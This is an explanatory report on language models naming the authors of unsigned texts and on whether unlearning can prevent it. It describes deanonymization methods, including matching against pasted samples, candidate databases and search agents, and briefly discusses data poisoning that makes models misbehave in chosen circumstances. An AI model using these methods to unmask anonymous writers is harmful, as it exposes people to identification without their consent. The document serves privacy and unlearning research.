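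Except in the ICML row, these figures exclude texts that Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, labelled as AI-generated. One of the researchers works for the company that makes Pangram. Excluding them makes a large difference for journal reviews. Pangram flagged 770 of the 1,559 reviews collected, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of those. If a chatbot wrote a review, little of the reviewer's own style is left to recognise.

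Accuracy per text also overstates how many people a model can name, because the easiest people to recognise tend to write more. Fable 5.2 named the right author for 31% of the Reddit comments, but it identified only 26% of the 860 users even once. Its successes were fairly stable across five runs of the Reddit test. It was right every time on 25% of comments and wrong every time on 63%.

Fable 5.2's stated confidence was also a useful guide to which answers were right, so a user who ignored its doubtful guesses would seldom be misled. On the public texts, it gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more.

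DeepSeek, the only model in the table with public weights, had an accuracy of 5% on the public texts, despite an average stated confidence of 43%. This is a problem for unlearning research because outside researchers can only change the weights of open models. It is hard to test whether unlearning stops a model from naming an author if the model could rarely do so before.

### Length and prominence

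Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Among the team's reviews, it was right on 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, which are much shorter. Two people wrote all the meta-reviews, though, so length may not fully explain the gap.

The author's prominence matters more. Desai and colleagues measured prominence by how often a Reddit account had posted or commented in the same forum over a year, and by how many ratings a fiction author's books had on Goodreads, a site for readers.

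| Author's prominence | Texts | Fable 5.2 (% right) | Opus 5.5 (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit: no activity | 47 | 2 | 0 |
| Reddit: 1–50 posts | 569 | 13 | 7 |
| Reddit: 51–200 posts | 254 | 33 | 18 |
| Reddit: 201–500 posts | 223 | 54 | 29 |
| Reddit: over 500 posts | 165 | 69 | 36 |
| Fiction: no Goodreads profile | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| Fiction: under 100 ratings | 39 | 18 | 3 |
| Fiction: 100–999 ratings | 34 | 24 | 9 |
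| Fiction: 1,000–10,000 ratings | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Fiction: over 10,000 ratings | 34 | 100 | 91 |

Models can identify authors who aren't famous. Most Reddit users write under a pseudonym, but Fable 5.2 could name the account behind 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, compared with 13% in a forum about anthropology. The researchers suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums because they want models that write good code.

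A model could benefit from an author's prominence without recognising anyone's style. For example, it would sometimes be right if it always named the busiest commenter in a forum. This can't explain much of the ICML result, because the average reviewer wrote only four or five of the 15,136 reviews, so repeating any one name would rarely be right. It might explain some of the Reddit successes, but a model that only named regulars would probably not be much more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

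Exposure in training is the more likely explanation, but nobody outside the companies can check it directly, so the researchers used the models' own familiarity ratings. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated as completely unfamiliar and 76% of those by people it rated as very familiar. The researchers also counted how often each reviewer's name appears near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, an open collection of training text. This count had a correlation of 0.31 with how often Fable 5.2 recognised the person, compared with 0.13 for the number of papers the person had published and 0.11 for their citations. All three measures are rough substitutes for how much of each person's writing was in Fable's training data.

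### Topic or style?

A model might name an author because it knows who works on a subject, not because it recognizes the prose. Desai and colleagues tested this on 34 recent papers that Pangram labelled as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 only five keywords on a paper's topic and asked it to name one senior and one early-career researcher who work on the problem. At least one of the two was an author of the paper in 12% of cases. With the title and abstract instead of keywords, this rose to 53%. When Opus 5.5 was given the full text and asked who wrote it, it correctly named an author for 76% of the papers.

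For papers, a summary of the content gives the model much of what it needs to name the author. The rest may come from style, or from the methods, technical details and citations that the abstract leaves out.

Journal reviews produced a very different result. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer for 28% of reviews when it read the review itself, but for only 2% when it had just the title and abstract of the paper under review, so knowing who works in a field is not enough. Reviewers sometimes reveal who they are by citing their own work, and Fable 5.2 named 80% of those who did. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation. When the researchers excluded them, Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy on reviews that Pangram hadn't flagged fell only from 31% to 25%.

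Paraphrasing is a more direct test because it can change the wording while keeping the content. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to make the author's style harder to identify without altering the meaning. They didn't rewrite the ICML reviews, because their ethics approval didn't cover it. Opus 5.5 then tried to name the original authors, and the last column gives its average over the two rewrites.

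| Collection | Original (% right) | Rewritten (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Team's own reviews | 41 | 16 |
| Reddit comments | 17 | 10 |
| Journal reviews | 21 | 15 |
| Stories | 20 | 16 |
| Papers | 35 | 31 |

Rewriting cut accuracy on the team's own reviews by more than half, which suggests that the wording mattered a lot there. Accuracy on papers hardly changed, as one would expect if the model mostly relied on content. Rewriting, which keeps a story's plot, characters and themes, did little to hide famous novelists either. Of 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 rated very familiar, it named the author of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 after.

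Style may matter less than these drops suggest, because the rewritten texts are AI-generated and models do poorly at naming a human author for AI-generated prose. It could also matter more, if the rewriting left some of the author's habits in place, such as how they order an argument.

Piper's trials are few but informative. Knowing who writes about politics could help a model identify her column, but it would help little with a fantasy novel or a review of an old film, since she had never published a film review. Kaufman's passage about a family gathering is also hard to identify by topic alone, though his email mentions dancers and musicians, which narrows the range of likely authors. Models must be relying partly on style in cases like these. Most successes probably depend on both topic and style, in proportions that vary with the kind of text, and no experiment in the study isolates style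 completely.

### Had the model seen it before?

Given the choice of texts, the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. The identities of the ICML reviewers were never public, and Opus 5.5 named the account behind 17% of Reddit comments that people posted after its release. But the models had presumably seen other writing by the same people.

A reader commenting on Piper's article suggested that the training data for Opus 4.7 might include her earlier attempts at this test, which she tries on each new model. The model could then have learned that Kelsey Piper is a good answer when someone asks it to guess an author. The reader thought this would explain how the model recognised an essay she wrote as a teenager.

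This theory can't account for the general ability. Thousands of conference reviewers and Reddit users are unlikely to have played guessing games with Claude, yet the newer models named many of them. Kaufman's success would also need a separate explanation. But the theory could still be partly right about Piper. It predicts that Opus 4.7 would too often name her as the author of other people's writing, and she would have needed to test passages by a range of strangers to check this.

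Information can also leak into the prompt from the user's account. Another of Piper's readers pasted in her passages and kept getting wrong names, then noticed that most of those names came from a list of writers in the reader's own settings. Without the list, the model repeatedly named Piper. Desai and colleagues had a similar problem in an early run, when a coding tool gave the model the account holder's email address and the model quoted it in its answer. They therefore ran nearly all of the authorship tests through programming interfaces that don't pass on account details.

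### What the model says about its guess

Asking a model how it identified an author is not a reliable way to separate style from topic. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed "Lost Child", a story in *The New Yorker*, to Joyce Carol Oates, and gave a combination of sentence structure and subject matter as the deciding factor. That explanation sounds reasonable, but the model may have constructed it afterwards.

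Some explanations are much less convincing. According to The Argument, Claude's justification for one correct guess was that effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible) famously love the film *To Be or Not to Be*, which Piper doubts. ChatGPT described her college essay as clearly the work of someone who would go on to explain complex policy for a living. She thinks the models detect small habits in the prose and then make up reasoning to support the name.

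Desai and colleagues tested this point experimentally, though on a different task, in which models judged whether a human or an AI had produced a text. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text was older than today's chatbots. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, the models' answers barely changed. Opus 5.5 and two other leading models each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on the prose and at most four on the ideas, no more than when the same prompt was run again.

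The researchers also checked the facts in models' explanations of the ICML guesses. Of the claims that could be assessed with a web search, 96% were supported. This shows that the models have learned a good deal about the field, but a true statement about a researcher needn't be the reason the model named them. The same caution applies to the finding that Fable's correct guesses tended to come with explanations about technical reasoning and earlier research. The paraphrasing and topic experiments are better evidence of what the guesses depend on, because they change the model's input and measure the effect on its answers.

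### Wrong guesses that land nearby

Piper also gave Claude passages by friends who have published little under their real names, and Claude failed to name them. One was a close friend with no public social media. Given this friend's messages from a private group chat, Claude guessed two other members of the chat, one of whom was Piper. With more passages, it guessed other mutual friends. It attributed a second friend's writing to yet another friend.

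Piper's explanation is that people pick up habits of style from their social circle. Friends also discuss the same subjects, so content could explain the guesses too. Or Claude may name these people whenever it reads informal, bookish prose. Piper doesn't report how often it named them for text written by strangers, so it is hard to tell how surprising the guesses are.

If the pattern is real, it fits the division between the attribution skill and style-name links. Claude could infer enough from the messages to get close to the right group of people, but it had no stored link between this friend's writing and her name, so it named someone similar for whom it did have a link. If naming needed only the skill, obscure authors should be about as easy to name as prominent ones.

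Desai and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning effort, roughly how much a model works through a problem before answering, on 442 Reddit comments. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as very familiar, accuracy was 88% at the lowest setting and 89% at the highest. For accounts rated a little familiar, it rose from 8% to 38%. For unfamiliar accounts, it stayed at zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8%. More reasoning seems to help a model use a weak link between a text and its author, but it does little when the model has no such link. The few successes on unfamiliar accounts may involve accounts that the model knew better than its rating suggested.

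Kaufman's college drafts show that a link can also be too narrow. The models could name him from 55 words of his recent prose, so they evidently had a link for him, but it didn't cover how he wrote in 2003.

These failures suggest a risk in removing the link between one author's style and name while leaving the attribution skill alone. The model might name someone who writes in a similar way, as Claude did with Piper's friend, instead of saying it doesn't know.

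## Does forgetting a named author stop a model from recognising that author's writing?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The closest experiments test whether a model that has stopped answering a question can still answer the reverse question, whether it can still imitate a style, and whether facts that were common in its training data are harder to remove.

The evidence suggests the answer depends on the forget set. A model that forgets facts about Ottoline Kesby would probably still recognise much of her prose. Forgetting her novels should remove most of that ability, but there is little evidence that current methods could do this, and they would probably work worst on authors who have published a lot.

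### The argument from direction

Benchmarks such as TOFU mostly train a model to stop answering questions that contain the author's name, such as "Where did Ottoline Kesby grow up?" When a model names her from memory, the prompt is instead a page of her prose without her name, and her name is the answer.

Maini and colleagues describe the goal of forgetting one author as changing how a model responds to questions about that author while changing its answers about other authors as little as possible. Nothing in an unsigned story marks it as a question about Kesby, so this kind of training does not specifically train the model to treat the story differently.

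Models also often learn a fact in only one direction, a problem Berglund and colleagues described in 2023 as the "reversal curse". *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) gives a general definition in which a model handles statements of the form aRb well but struggles with bR⁻¹a, where R⁻¹ is the inverse of the relation R. Suppose the training data links Kesby to *The Ice Quay* only in the sentence "Kesby's first novel was *The Ice Quay*." The model may give the title when asked about Kesby but fail to name Kesby when asked who wrote *The Ice Quay*.

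A likely cause of the reversal curse is that models train on text from left to right, so they get much more practice at predicting what follows a name than at predicting the name from what usually follows it. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that also training on reversed copies of the text, with each name kept in its normal word order, reduces the problem and sometimes eliminates it.

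Even a model that can recall a fact in both directions may store each direction separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examines models that overcame the reversal curse through training that hid parts of each fact and had the model fill them in. Their internal representations of a fact and its reverse were still far apart, which suggests two stored entries. If so, removing one might not remove the other. With one of the two training methods, accuracy on reverse questions was zero unless the training had sometimes hidden the item the model later had to name.

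That last result suggests that the position of an author's name in the training data matters. A novel has the name on its title page, before the prose, so predicting the prose from the name mainly teaches a model to write like Kesby. To learn to name her from her prose, the model may need text in which her name comes after her words, such as a quotation with her name underneath or a note about the author on the last page. Nobody appears to have checked this for style, but one result from Desai and colleagues suggests that imitating an author and identifying one are at least connected. Claude's imitations of Reddit users were much more recognisable when it could also identify those users' real comments.

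The analogy with the reversal curse is also limited, because recognising Kesby's prose means combining many weak clues and isn't simply the reverse of recalling a stored fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that a reverse question is valid only if the original fact supports it. "Kesby writes 'whilst'" doesn't imply that whoever writes "whilst" is Kesby.

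### Unlearning and reverse questions

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, tested whether a model trained to forget a fact in one direction also forgets it in reverse. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and trained two models to forget them using only direct questions. They then asked the models the inverse questions. For example, the inverse of "What is the capital of France?" is "Which country has Paris as its capital?"

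Their score is 1 minus ROUGE, the measure of shared wording that TOFU also uses, so a higher score means more forgetting. The table shows some of the results, including those for their own method, NEDS, which also trains the model on related facts that it should keep.

| Model | Method | Direct questions | Inverse questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Llama-3-8B | NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 |
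| Llama-3-8B | NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.253 | 0.364 |
| Mistral-7B | Gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.322 |
| Mistral-7B | NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 |
| Mistral-7B | NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 |

Gradient ascent on Mistral fits the argument from direction best, because the model lost almost all of its direct answers and became slightly better at the inverse questions. NPO on Llama also affected direct questions far more than inverse ones. But NPO on Mistral doubled the inverse score, and NEDS on Llama raised it from about 0.1 to 0.7. Forgetting can therefore carry over to inverse questions, though how much depends on the method and the model.

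Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Erasing Without Remembering* that when a model unlearns a fact, it should also stop answering the reverse question. In their example, a model that unlearns the answer to "Who is the son of Prince Charles?" should also stop naming Charles when a user asks who Prince William's father is. They tested 13 unlearning methods and found that the methods typically removed only the exact wording used for unlearning. The models could still recall paraphrased answers and held the target facts in their middle layers.

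All of these reverse questions are still short questions about facts, and most contain a name or title that is closely tied to the answer. An unsigned story may contain nothing of the kind. A mathematical result from Dahal and colleagues helps to show why this could matter. Let z be a model's internal representation of an input. Suppose an update to the weights of size ‖Δθ‖ moves the representation of a forgotten question i by ‖Δzᵢ‖. If the update is small enough for a linear approximation to hold, then for any other input j,

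‖Δzⱼ‖ ≥ ‖Δzᵢ‖ − L‖zⱼ − zᵢ‖‖Δθ‖,

where L limits how quickly the effect of an update can change from one input to another. Inputs close to the forgotten question have to move with it. Beyond a certain distance the right-hand side is negative, and the formula guarantees nothing. A reworded question about Kesby's childhood is presumably close to the original, while a page of her fiction is probably much further away. The page's representation might still move, but nothing in this result requires it to.

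A developer could instead target the name itself. *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concepts Inference and Data Poisoning* (2024) describes a method that fine-tunes a model on TOFU answers with asterisks in place of the author's name and the five most important words. Afterwards, the name appeared in at most 2.5% of answers to the original questions and 0.5% of answers to paraphrased ones. If this carried over to unsigned prose, the model could no longer name Kesby as the author. But it might still recognise her writing and describe the author as a crime novelist from Grimsby, in which case the method would have suppressed her name without removing the link between her style and her name.

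### Three forget sets for one author

The argument from direction applies mainly to unlearning that uses questions about a person. A developer who wants a model to stop recognising Kesby's prose could choose other material for the forget set. The table compares what would happen if the developer could retrain the model without each of three possible forget sets.

| Forget set | What the retrained model could still learn from | Likely effect on naming Kesby from new prose |
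|---|---|---|
| Facts about her (interviews, reviews, reference articles) | Four novels under her name | Style-name link mostly intact, with fewer facts to help |
| Her own writings | Reviews that quote and describe her prose, and facts about her life | Style-name link much weaker, but content can still give her away |
| Both, plus quotations of her by others | Almost nothing | Little or no basis for naming her |

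The first set would help most for people whose content identifies them. Claude Opus 5.5 could often name the author of a research paper from its title and abstract, and it would presumably do so less often if it didn't know who worked on what. But a researcher's papers also show what she works on, so leaving them in the training data would limit the effect. The first set would probably help a novelist less, because the novels alone would teach the model that someone called Kesby writes about fishing ports and dislikes "however".

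The second set removes nearly all the examples that connect her name with her way of writing, so it should weaken that link far more than the first set, even though the model could still say where she grew up. Criticism and reviews would still leave some traces of the link. A critic may have written that Kesby lets dialogue run for half a page without saying who is speaking, and a model with the attribution skill might connect that description with an unsigned page. Reviews also quote her, often with her name after the quotation, and that order may matter most for learning to name her.

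Only the third set removes those traces, and it is the hardest to put together. *RWKU* compares finding every training example behind one piece of knowledge to searching for a needle in a haystack, so it has the model write texts about the target and uses those as the forget set. That may be reasonable for facts, but a model asked to write about Kesby would produce biography in its own prose. That forget set would be closest to the first one in the table, however long it was.

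A developer could instead ask the model to write pages in Kesby's style, then train it to unlearn them. The pages would at least include the model's version of her habits, but they could lack some features that the model uses to recognise her writing.

### What retraining would remove

Yoon and colleagues count persistent habits of style among the capabilities a model may derive from its training data. They argue that a test for these derived capabilities should use new tasks, not prompts from the forget set, and should compare the unlearned model with a reference model trained without the forget set.

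If the forget set is Kesby's own writings, the tester needs to do more than check that the model can't continue a passage from one of her novels. Given a new story by her, the unlearned model should name her no more often than the reference model does. The unlearned model should also still be able to tell whether two unsigned stories share an author.

Some arithmetic shows how little one author contributes to the general skill. Suppose a much more prolific writer than Kesby has 2.7 million tokens in the training data. That is about two million words, or twenty long novels. If the whole corpus has 10 trillion tokens, the author's share is

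2.7 × 10⁶ ÷ 10¹³ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷,

or 0.27 tokens per million. The forget set would contain all of this author's own writing, and so most of the basis for the style-name link, but almost none of the text that taught the model to compare writers. Even a thousand equally prolific authors would make up less than 0.03% of the corpus. A model retrained without any one of them should keep its attribution skill. A method that destroyed the skill to remove one author would have gone too far.

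A small share of the training data can have a large effect. Yoon and colleagues discuss data poisoning, in which an attacker adds a few examples that make a model misbehave in chosen circumstances. Those examples work because the attacker designed them to teach something that the rest of the data doesn't. One novelist's books, by contrast, teach little about identifying authors in general that other books couldn't also teach.

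Poisoning also gives a reason to doubt current unlearning methods. Yoon and colleagues cite work by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the methods often failed to remove the poisoned behaviour, even though the forget set consisted entirely of the poisoned examples. Like the poisoned behaviour, the ability to recognise a new Kesby story extends beyond the training examples, so unlearning her novels could fail in a similar way. The comparison is loose, because an attacker chooses poisoned examples to have a strong effect and Kesby wrote her novels for other reasons.

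A direct experiment seems feasible, although few open models can name many authors from memory. Following TOFU's design, researchers could fine-tune an open model on signed prose by a few dozen little-known writers until it could name them from unsigned pages it hadn't seen. They could fine-tune a second copy without one of the writers to serve as a reference, which Yoon and colleagues accept for fine-tuned models. They could then unlearn that writer from the first copy and test whether the two copies name the writer equally rarely. This would be easier than making a model forget a real author from its original training, so a failure would be more informative than a success.

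### Unlearning and imitation

The closest published experiment measures whether a model can still write like an author after unlearning. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, made about 500 pairs of prompts and passages from works by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900. Each prompt asked for a scene in the style of the work or its author, and the answer was a passage of roughly 200 to 800 tokens from the original. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on all the pairs, separately in English and modern Dutch translation, then used NPO to unlearn about 130 of the pairs.

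Another language model, GPT-5-nano, scored the output's similarity to the original passage from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (identical or nearly so). One score covered writing style, including vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical patterns, organisation and tone, and another covered narrative voice. Before fine-tuning, these two scores averaged 0.18 in English and 0.08 in Dutch on the passages later forgotten. After fine-tuning, the averages were 1.00 and 0.97. Unlearning lowered both scores to between about 0.25 and 0.35. The same scores on the material that the model was meant to keep stayed at about 0.83 to 0.86.

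NPO greatly reduced imitation of the forgotten works but affected imitation of the others much less. Exact copying of forgotten passages fell from nearly 100% to zero, but some similarity of style remained. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that unlearning removes literal copying but leaves traces of style.

That may be true, but the experiment can't show how much of the remaining similarity comes from the forgotten books. The original model received prompts about general scenarios and themes, whereas the unlearned model received the detailed prompts from its training. A prompt that describes a particular scene could produce a more similar passage even from a model that had never seen the book. Scharrenberg and Sun also report that no unlearned model was statistically equivalent to the original one, but the table they cite compares the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones and covers only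 the retained works.

The near-perfect style scores could also simply reflect copying, because the fine-tuned model reproduced its training passages almost word for word. Those passages were AI translations, mostly by one model. Some features of plot and narration would survive translation, but small habits of word choice, which are often the most useful for identifying an author, would mostly be the translator's. The forget set also mixed authors whose works were all to be forgotten with single books by authors whose other books stayed in the retain set, so a model could legitimately keep much of the second group's style.

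The experiment still gives some reason to expect that unlearning an author's writings would affect recognition. It shows that a method can change how a model writes in response to prompts about forgotten books, and Desai and colleagues found that imitation and recognition tend to go together. But the model in the experiment had to write prose from a description of a scene, while attribution involves naming the author of existing prose. A model might lose much of its ability to write like Kesby and still recognise her writing when given a passage of it.

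### Frequency and prolific authors

How often something appears in a model's training data also affects how easily the model forgets it. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. One group of people appeared ten times as often as the others, each time in a differently worded biography. The researchers then made the models unlearn a fact about these people, such as their employer, using questions and answers rather than the biographies.

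In their smallest model, with 20 million weights, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the questions to below 20% for both the frequent and the infrequent people, so by the usual test the model had forgotten both groups about equally well. But when the researchers gave the model the start of a biography and let it continue up to the missing fact, its accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher for the frequent people than for the infrequent ones. When the model was instead trained to reply "I don't know", its accuracy at completing biographies never fell below 98% for either group.

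The gap between the two tests was wider in larger models, which stopped answering the questions but kept more of their ability to complete the biographies. The largest had only 210 million weights, so it isn't clear whether the trend holds for models the size of Claude or ChatGPT.

The completion test matters for authorship because an unsigned story, like the test's prompts, is ordinary text rather than a question about a person. If unlearning mainly changes how a model answers questions, knowledge it uses when processing continuous prose may survive.

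Krishnan and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data is public. They counted how often the two items in a pair, such as a country and its capital or a book and its author, appeared near each other in that data, and compared common pairs with pairs at least a hundred times rarer. The model forgot the rare pairs more easily. Even when it stopped answering questions about common pairs, it kept at least 99% of its original performance on a true-or-false test. In the book questions, as in attribution, the answer is the author's name, but the clue is a title rather than a page of prose.

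A prolific author repeats the same writing habits across many different pages. If style behaves like the facts in these experiments, each book would strengthen the link between the author's name and prose and make it harder to remove. Prolific authors would also have more quotations, reviews and unofficial copies in the training data, so a developer would be more likely to miss some when compiling the forget set.

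If so, unlearning would be least effective at making prominent authors anonymous, although models identify them most often, and most effective for people who have written little under their own names, whom models seldom identify anyway. People between the two groups might benefit most. A blogger with a hundred signed posts, for example, could be recognisable now but have a link between style and name that is weak enough for unlearning to remove. These predictions rest on evidence about facts, and nobody has measured how the amount of an author's writing affects the removal of a link between style and name.

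### Would the guesses move to someone else?

If unlearning does stop a model from naming Kesby, the model may name a similar writer instead, as Claude seems to have done with Kelsey Piper's friend.

In the simplest case, unlearning removes Kesby from the possible answers and leaves the others in the same proportions. If P(a) is the original probability of answer a, the new probability is

P′(a) = P(a) ÷ (1 − P(Kesby)).

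Suppose Kesby wrote an unsigned story, and the model originally gave a probability of 0.60 to Kesby, 0.20 to an invented rival called Ann Tolliver, 0.12 to all other writers together, and 0.08 to "I don't know". If Kesby is removed as an option, Tolliver rises to 0.50, the other writers to 0.30, and "I don't know" to only 0.20. The model is then most likely to name Tolliver as the author of Kesby's story.

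A real model might not keep those proportions, and one never trained on Kesby's work might answer "I don't know" more often. But Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may give plausible false answers, as an expected result of removing the evidence in the forget set. By the retraining standard, naming Tolliver would be correct if the reference model also named her, though it would still be a problem for Tolliver, who had not requested any unlearning.

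Unlearning could also damage the model's link to Tolliver. Pages by Tolliver that resemble Kesby's may have similar internal representations. If the developer trains the model to forget Kesby's pages, the result from Dahal and colleagues implies that representations close enough to the forgotten ones must move too. The developer could protect this link by training on Tolliver's signed prose at the same time, much as NEDS trains on related facts, but this might well make the model even more likely to attribute Kesby's work to her.

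Training the model to reply "I don't know" would avoid false accusations. But to give that reply for Kesby's pages and still name other authors normally, the model must be able to tell which pages are Kesby's. Its weights would have to keep some form of the link that unlearning was meant to remove, and a user could work out who wrote the page from an unusual refusal.

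## Does forgetting hold when the author's texts are in the prompt or can be found online?

Unlearning changes only a model's weights, so it gives an author little protection when the model can read her texts in the prompt or online. Someone who suspects that Ottoline Kesby wrote an unsigned story can paste chapters from her novels into the prompt next to it, and someone with no suspect can let the model search the web. Unlearning may still make identification take more work when an author's texts are hard to find, but models can seldom name such authors from memory anyway.

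### Ununlearning

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, use that word for the return of forgotten knowledge through the prompt. It depends on in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task or an idea from text in its prompt without any change to its weights. Let M be the original model, M̂ the same model after unlearning, x a question about the forgotten material, and p some text that a user adds. Ununlearning succeeds when

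M̂(p + x) ≈ M(x),

which means that the unlearned model, given the extra text, answers much as the original did.

In one of their examples, a model has perfectly forgotten tigers. It still has the idea of a cat, and it still has "big" and "striped", because it needs them for other animals such as zebras. A user can explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat and then ask about tigers. The argument behind the example has five steps:

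1. The best possible result of unlearning is a model that never saw the forget set.
2. That model can still learn from its prompt, because it gained this ability from the rest of its training data.
3. It also still has the simpler ideas that make up the forgotten one, because other things it should know depend on them.
4. A user can put whatever is missing into the prompt.
5. So the model can use the forgotten knowledge again, and a better unlearning method would not prevent this.

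Suppose a company achieves exact unlearning by retraining its model without Kesby's novels or any text that mentions her. The new model can still compare texts, because it learned to do that from other people's writing. If a user supplies the unsigned story along with labelled chapters by Kesby and four other crime writers, the prompt contains the evidence the company removed from the training data, and the model can pick Kesby as the author.

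The argument is in one way stronger for an author than for a tiger. A user has to know what a tiger is to reintroduce it, but can paste in Kesby's chapters without knowing what makes her prose distinctive.

Shumailov and colleagues restrict their argument to developers who want a model to be unable to do something, such as help with weapons. They explicitly leave out unlearning for privacy, so they don't apply the argument to cases like Kesby's. Its five steps don't depend on the developer's purpose, but the conclusion means something different in each case. Unlearning a forbidden weapon fails its purpose if the model can still reason about the weapon, whereas a model that matches Kesby's story to her chapters still meets the retraining standard, because it would do the same for a writer it had never come across. She would have grounds for complaint only if she had expected forgetting to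 make her anonymous.

They propose filtering the model's inputs and outputs as a remedy, although they doubt that any filter can be complete. A filter that looks for Kesby's name would fail if the user relabelled her chapters "Author C". A filter that recognised her style would need a stored profile of it, which is what she wanted the company to delete.

*UnUnlearning* contains no experiments, so how well a model can use the supplied text is a separate question.

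### Unlearning can damage the use of supplied text

Real unlearning methods only approximate retraining, and they can leave a model worse at using information in its prompt than a retrained model would be. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) applied six methods to two models that had learned about TOFU's invented authors. They then asked the models about the forgotten authors, this time with the correct answer in the prompt.

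Every unlearning method made the models worse at answering questions when the prompt included the answer. On the smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, performance fell by 15.5% to 100%, and gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU all brought it close to zero. One question asked how Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti brings his native Kuwait into his French-focused writing. Five of the six unlearned models answered incorrectly even though the prompt included the answer. RMU's output was repeated nonsense syllables.

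If the same thing happened with prose, approximate unlearning might protect Kesby by accident, because the model would handle her chapters badly. She couldn't count on this for long, because Peng and colleagues regard the effect as damage and have a way to repair it. They add a term to the training objective that keeps the model's answers close to the original model's whenever the prompt supplies the forgotten fact. With this term, the average score for three methods rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on the larger Qwen3-8B, where 1 is perfect. When the prompt didn't supply the facts, forgetting changed by only two or three percentage points.

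The accidental protection might also be easy to get around, because the TOFU questions contain the forgotten author's name and a user could replace Kesby's name with an anonymous label. If the forget set included her novels, the damage could extend to her prose, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Matching and verification

A model that has forgotten Kesby is in the same position as one that never learned about her, so the relevant evidence comes from tests that give the model texts but no useful names.

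Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *AIDBench*. They collected 24,095 machine-learning papers by 1,500 authors. In the simplest version, they picked two authors with ten papers each, gave a model one abstract, and asked which of the other 19 were most likely by the same person. The prompt contained no authors' names. GPT-4-turbo's first choice was right 83% of the time, compared with 47% for random guessing. With five authors and 50 papers, it was right 53% of the time, compared with 18% for guessing.

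Those prompts told the model to ignore topic and focus on language. When Wen and colleagues dropped that instruction, accuracy with five authors rose to 70%, so some of the success probably came from researchers writing repeatedly about the same subjects. Each figure comes from only ten groups of authors, and the results varied widely between them.

Verification was much weaker when topic couldn't help. In a test on *Guardian* opinion articles, the matching pairs were by one author on different topics, and the other pairs were by different authors on the same topic. With equal numbers of each, GPT-4-turbo's "same author" answers were right 74% of the time, and it found about half of the matching pairs. When three-quarters of the pairs were by different authors, fewer than half of its "same author" answers were right.

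GPT-4-turbo is now several generations old. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) is a larger and more recent test, with 428,150 texts by 153,825 people in ten languages. It tested 47 neural models, all general-purpose language models or embedding models with no special training in authorship. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. It cannot output a name, so its results here do not depend on a link between a style and a name.

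For each of 21,002 test texts, the models ranked 21,808 candidates by similarity. The best model put a text by the right author in its top five for 25.8% of the test texts, compared with 19.7% for a simple method that counts short sequences of characters. Results look far better for verification, where the best model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had an equal error rate of 7.6%. This means that, at the same threshold, it wrongly accepted 7.6% of pairs by different authors and wrongly rejected 7.6% of pairs by the same author.

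The two results are compatible because of the number of candidates. A false acceptance rate of 7.6% over 21,808 candidates gives

0.076 × 21,808 ≈ 1,657

wrong texts that pass the test, alongside one or two right ones. With five suspects, four of them innocent, and one sample from each, the expected number of wrong acceptances is only 4 × 0.076 ≈ 0.3. Matching is therefore most dangerous to an author when someone already has a short list.

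The 7.6% is probably too optimistic for five crime writers, though. The pairs by different authors include texts in different languages and genres, which are easy to tell apart. Huang and colleagues also split long documents into pieces, so some same-author pairs may come from one book. They warn that some overlap may remain despite their checks.

Longer texts were much easier to attribute. The best model for each length placed the right author in its top five for 19% of texts of up to ten tokens, and for 54% of texts over 500 tokens. Kesby's story would fall into the over-500 group. Research papers were the easiest genre (84%), and reviews of films and other media were the hardest (9%).

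### With and without a database

Someone with no suspects has to find candidates before comparing them. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built a GPT-4.1 agent (a language model that can use tools) to do both for news articles. In their matching method, called SALA, software measures features such as average word length, sentence length and punctuation count, and the model uses these measurements to judge whether two articles share an author.

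They ran the agent with web search alone, and again with a database of authors and sample articles prepared in advance. The first three rows of the table cover the search for an unknown author. In the other two, the user already has one or three suspects, and half of the articles are by other people. Those rows give F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's identifications that are right) and recall (the share of the suspects' articles that it identifies correctly).

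| Test | Web search only | With database |
|---|---|---|
| Right author among 20 candidates | 1.2% | 78.1% |
| Right author among 100 candidates | 21.1% | 93.1% |
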